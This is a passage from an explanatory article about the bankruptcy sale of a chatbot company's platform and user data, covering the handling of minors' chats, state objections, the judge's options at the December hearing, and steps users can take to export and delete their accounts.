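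The data that Smirks and Pangs doesn't buy will stay with Character Technologies, which will have few staff and no platform after the sale closes. The announcement doesn't say whether the company will delete it. Immediate deletion would protect the children best, but Kentucky and other states may need some of the data as evidence in their lawsuits and investigations. As in Toysmart, the judge could name someone to guard the data and later destroy it. The judge could also order that the sale proceeds be used to pay for security, limit access to investigators and set a date for the destruction.

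If the buyer takes over the contracts for the servers that store the chats, the company must move or erase the minors' data, including backups, before the closing. Otherwise the buyer would hold data it had agreed not to buy.

### The ombudsman's reports and the objections still open

As of 6 December 2026, coverage of the case has reported no findings or recommendations from Thomson. Bot Mutiny's summary of the North Carolina attorney general's 30 November statement mentions none.

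No response from the states or the U.S. Trustee to the new exclusion had come to light by that date either. The states' earlier demands were broader than the exclusion because they also covered other sensitive data. North Carolina said in its release that the data includes records of "users' mental health crises", which the exclusion would not cover for adults.

The *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* bars new challenges to the selection of Smirks and Pangs because it is a stalking horse. But parties may still object to changes in its contract, so the states could argue at the hearing that the age exclusion is too vague. If Immersive took over the purchase, parties could also challenge Immersive's identity and plans.

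### What the judge can do

The court has scheduled the hearing on both sales for 7 and 8 December, so there is no result as of 6 December. Judge Shannon can approve the platform sale as proposed, attach conditions, exclude some of the data, postpone a decision or refuse. Smalley noted in October that the court's power to restrict the sale of user data includes the power to block it.

If he approves the sale without changes, users will depend on the contract, the general law and the buyer's goodwill. Conditions could bind the buyer to the existing privacy policy, guarantee deletion rights and restrict resale. The signed contract let Smirks and Pangs withdraw over such duties, as Rijo found, but that threat is weaker now that a second bidder, Immersive, has offered nearly as much cash. If Smirks and Pangs withdrew over a privacy condition that Immersive accepted, creditors would receive $2.2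 million less in cash, though the total difference would also depend on the non-cash parts of the bids. But Immersive might object to the same condition, and changing buyers would take time.

The judge could also remove more data from the sale than the company has offered to hold back. He could let the buyer receive idle accounts only after their owners log in and agree, which would not affect active users. He could also exclude chats that users wrote before they turned 18. Removing all the chats would be much harder to reconcile with keeping the platform open, since returning users expect their characters to remember them.

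Jones accepts that the court wants to sell the assets before they lose value, but thinks it should pause the sale of the data and models until it knows how the company built the models. At the company's August rate of loss, a month's pause would cost about a third of the winning cash bid. A shorter pause might cost much less. The company expects to close both sales around 31 December, and an order normally takes effect after 14 days. The judge could therefore take until 17 December to study Thomson's advice and still leave the full 14 days for an appeal before the sales close.

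If the judge finds that the sale would break the law, he can't approve it in that form. A refusal would not by itself protect anyone's chats, because they would stay with a company that is running out of money. Immersive would face the same legal obstacle if it wanted the data. The judge would then have to decide whether someone should secure the archive or destroy it.

If the states lost, then because of section 363(m) they would need a court to pause the sale before it closed. California asked for a pause in the 23andMe case but did not get one.

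### What users can do before the closing

Users can act before the ruling. The company hasn't announced when it will finalize the list of accounts to transfer, so acting well before 31 December is safer. The order of the steps matters because deletion may be permanent.

1. Export the account first. Anyone who might have a legal claim against the company should keep the export and speak to a lawyer before deleting anything, because the chats may be evidence.
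2. Edit personal details out of any character shared with others, since the company may keep that character after the account is gone.
3. Delete the account. The privacy policy says users can do this from their profile page, according to ConductAtlas.
4. Save the confirmation, or a screenshot with the date.

Parents should check whether their child has an account with an adult's birth date, because the exclusion may miss it. People who want to keep using the service can keep their accounts and delete the conversations they least want a new owner to have.

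A formal legal request for deletion may be too slow. California gives companies 45 days to answer one, so a reply to a request sent on 6 December might not arrive until 20 January. The European Union's limit is generally one month. Users who object to AI training also have a reason to delete their accounts. Terms.Law (2026), a legal-information site, found in an automated assessment that the 1 July policy does not give every user a way to opt out of training, and that users' rights depend on where they live. Deletion keeps a chat out of future training only if the company actually erases it.

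The general deadline for objecting to the sale has passed, but users can still complain to their state attorney general. Stretto, the company's claims agent, posts the court filings at cases.stretto.com/chartech. Thomson's reports and any sale order should appear there unless the court seals them.
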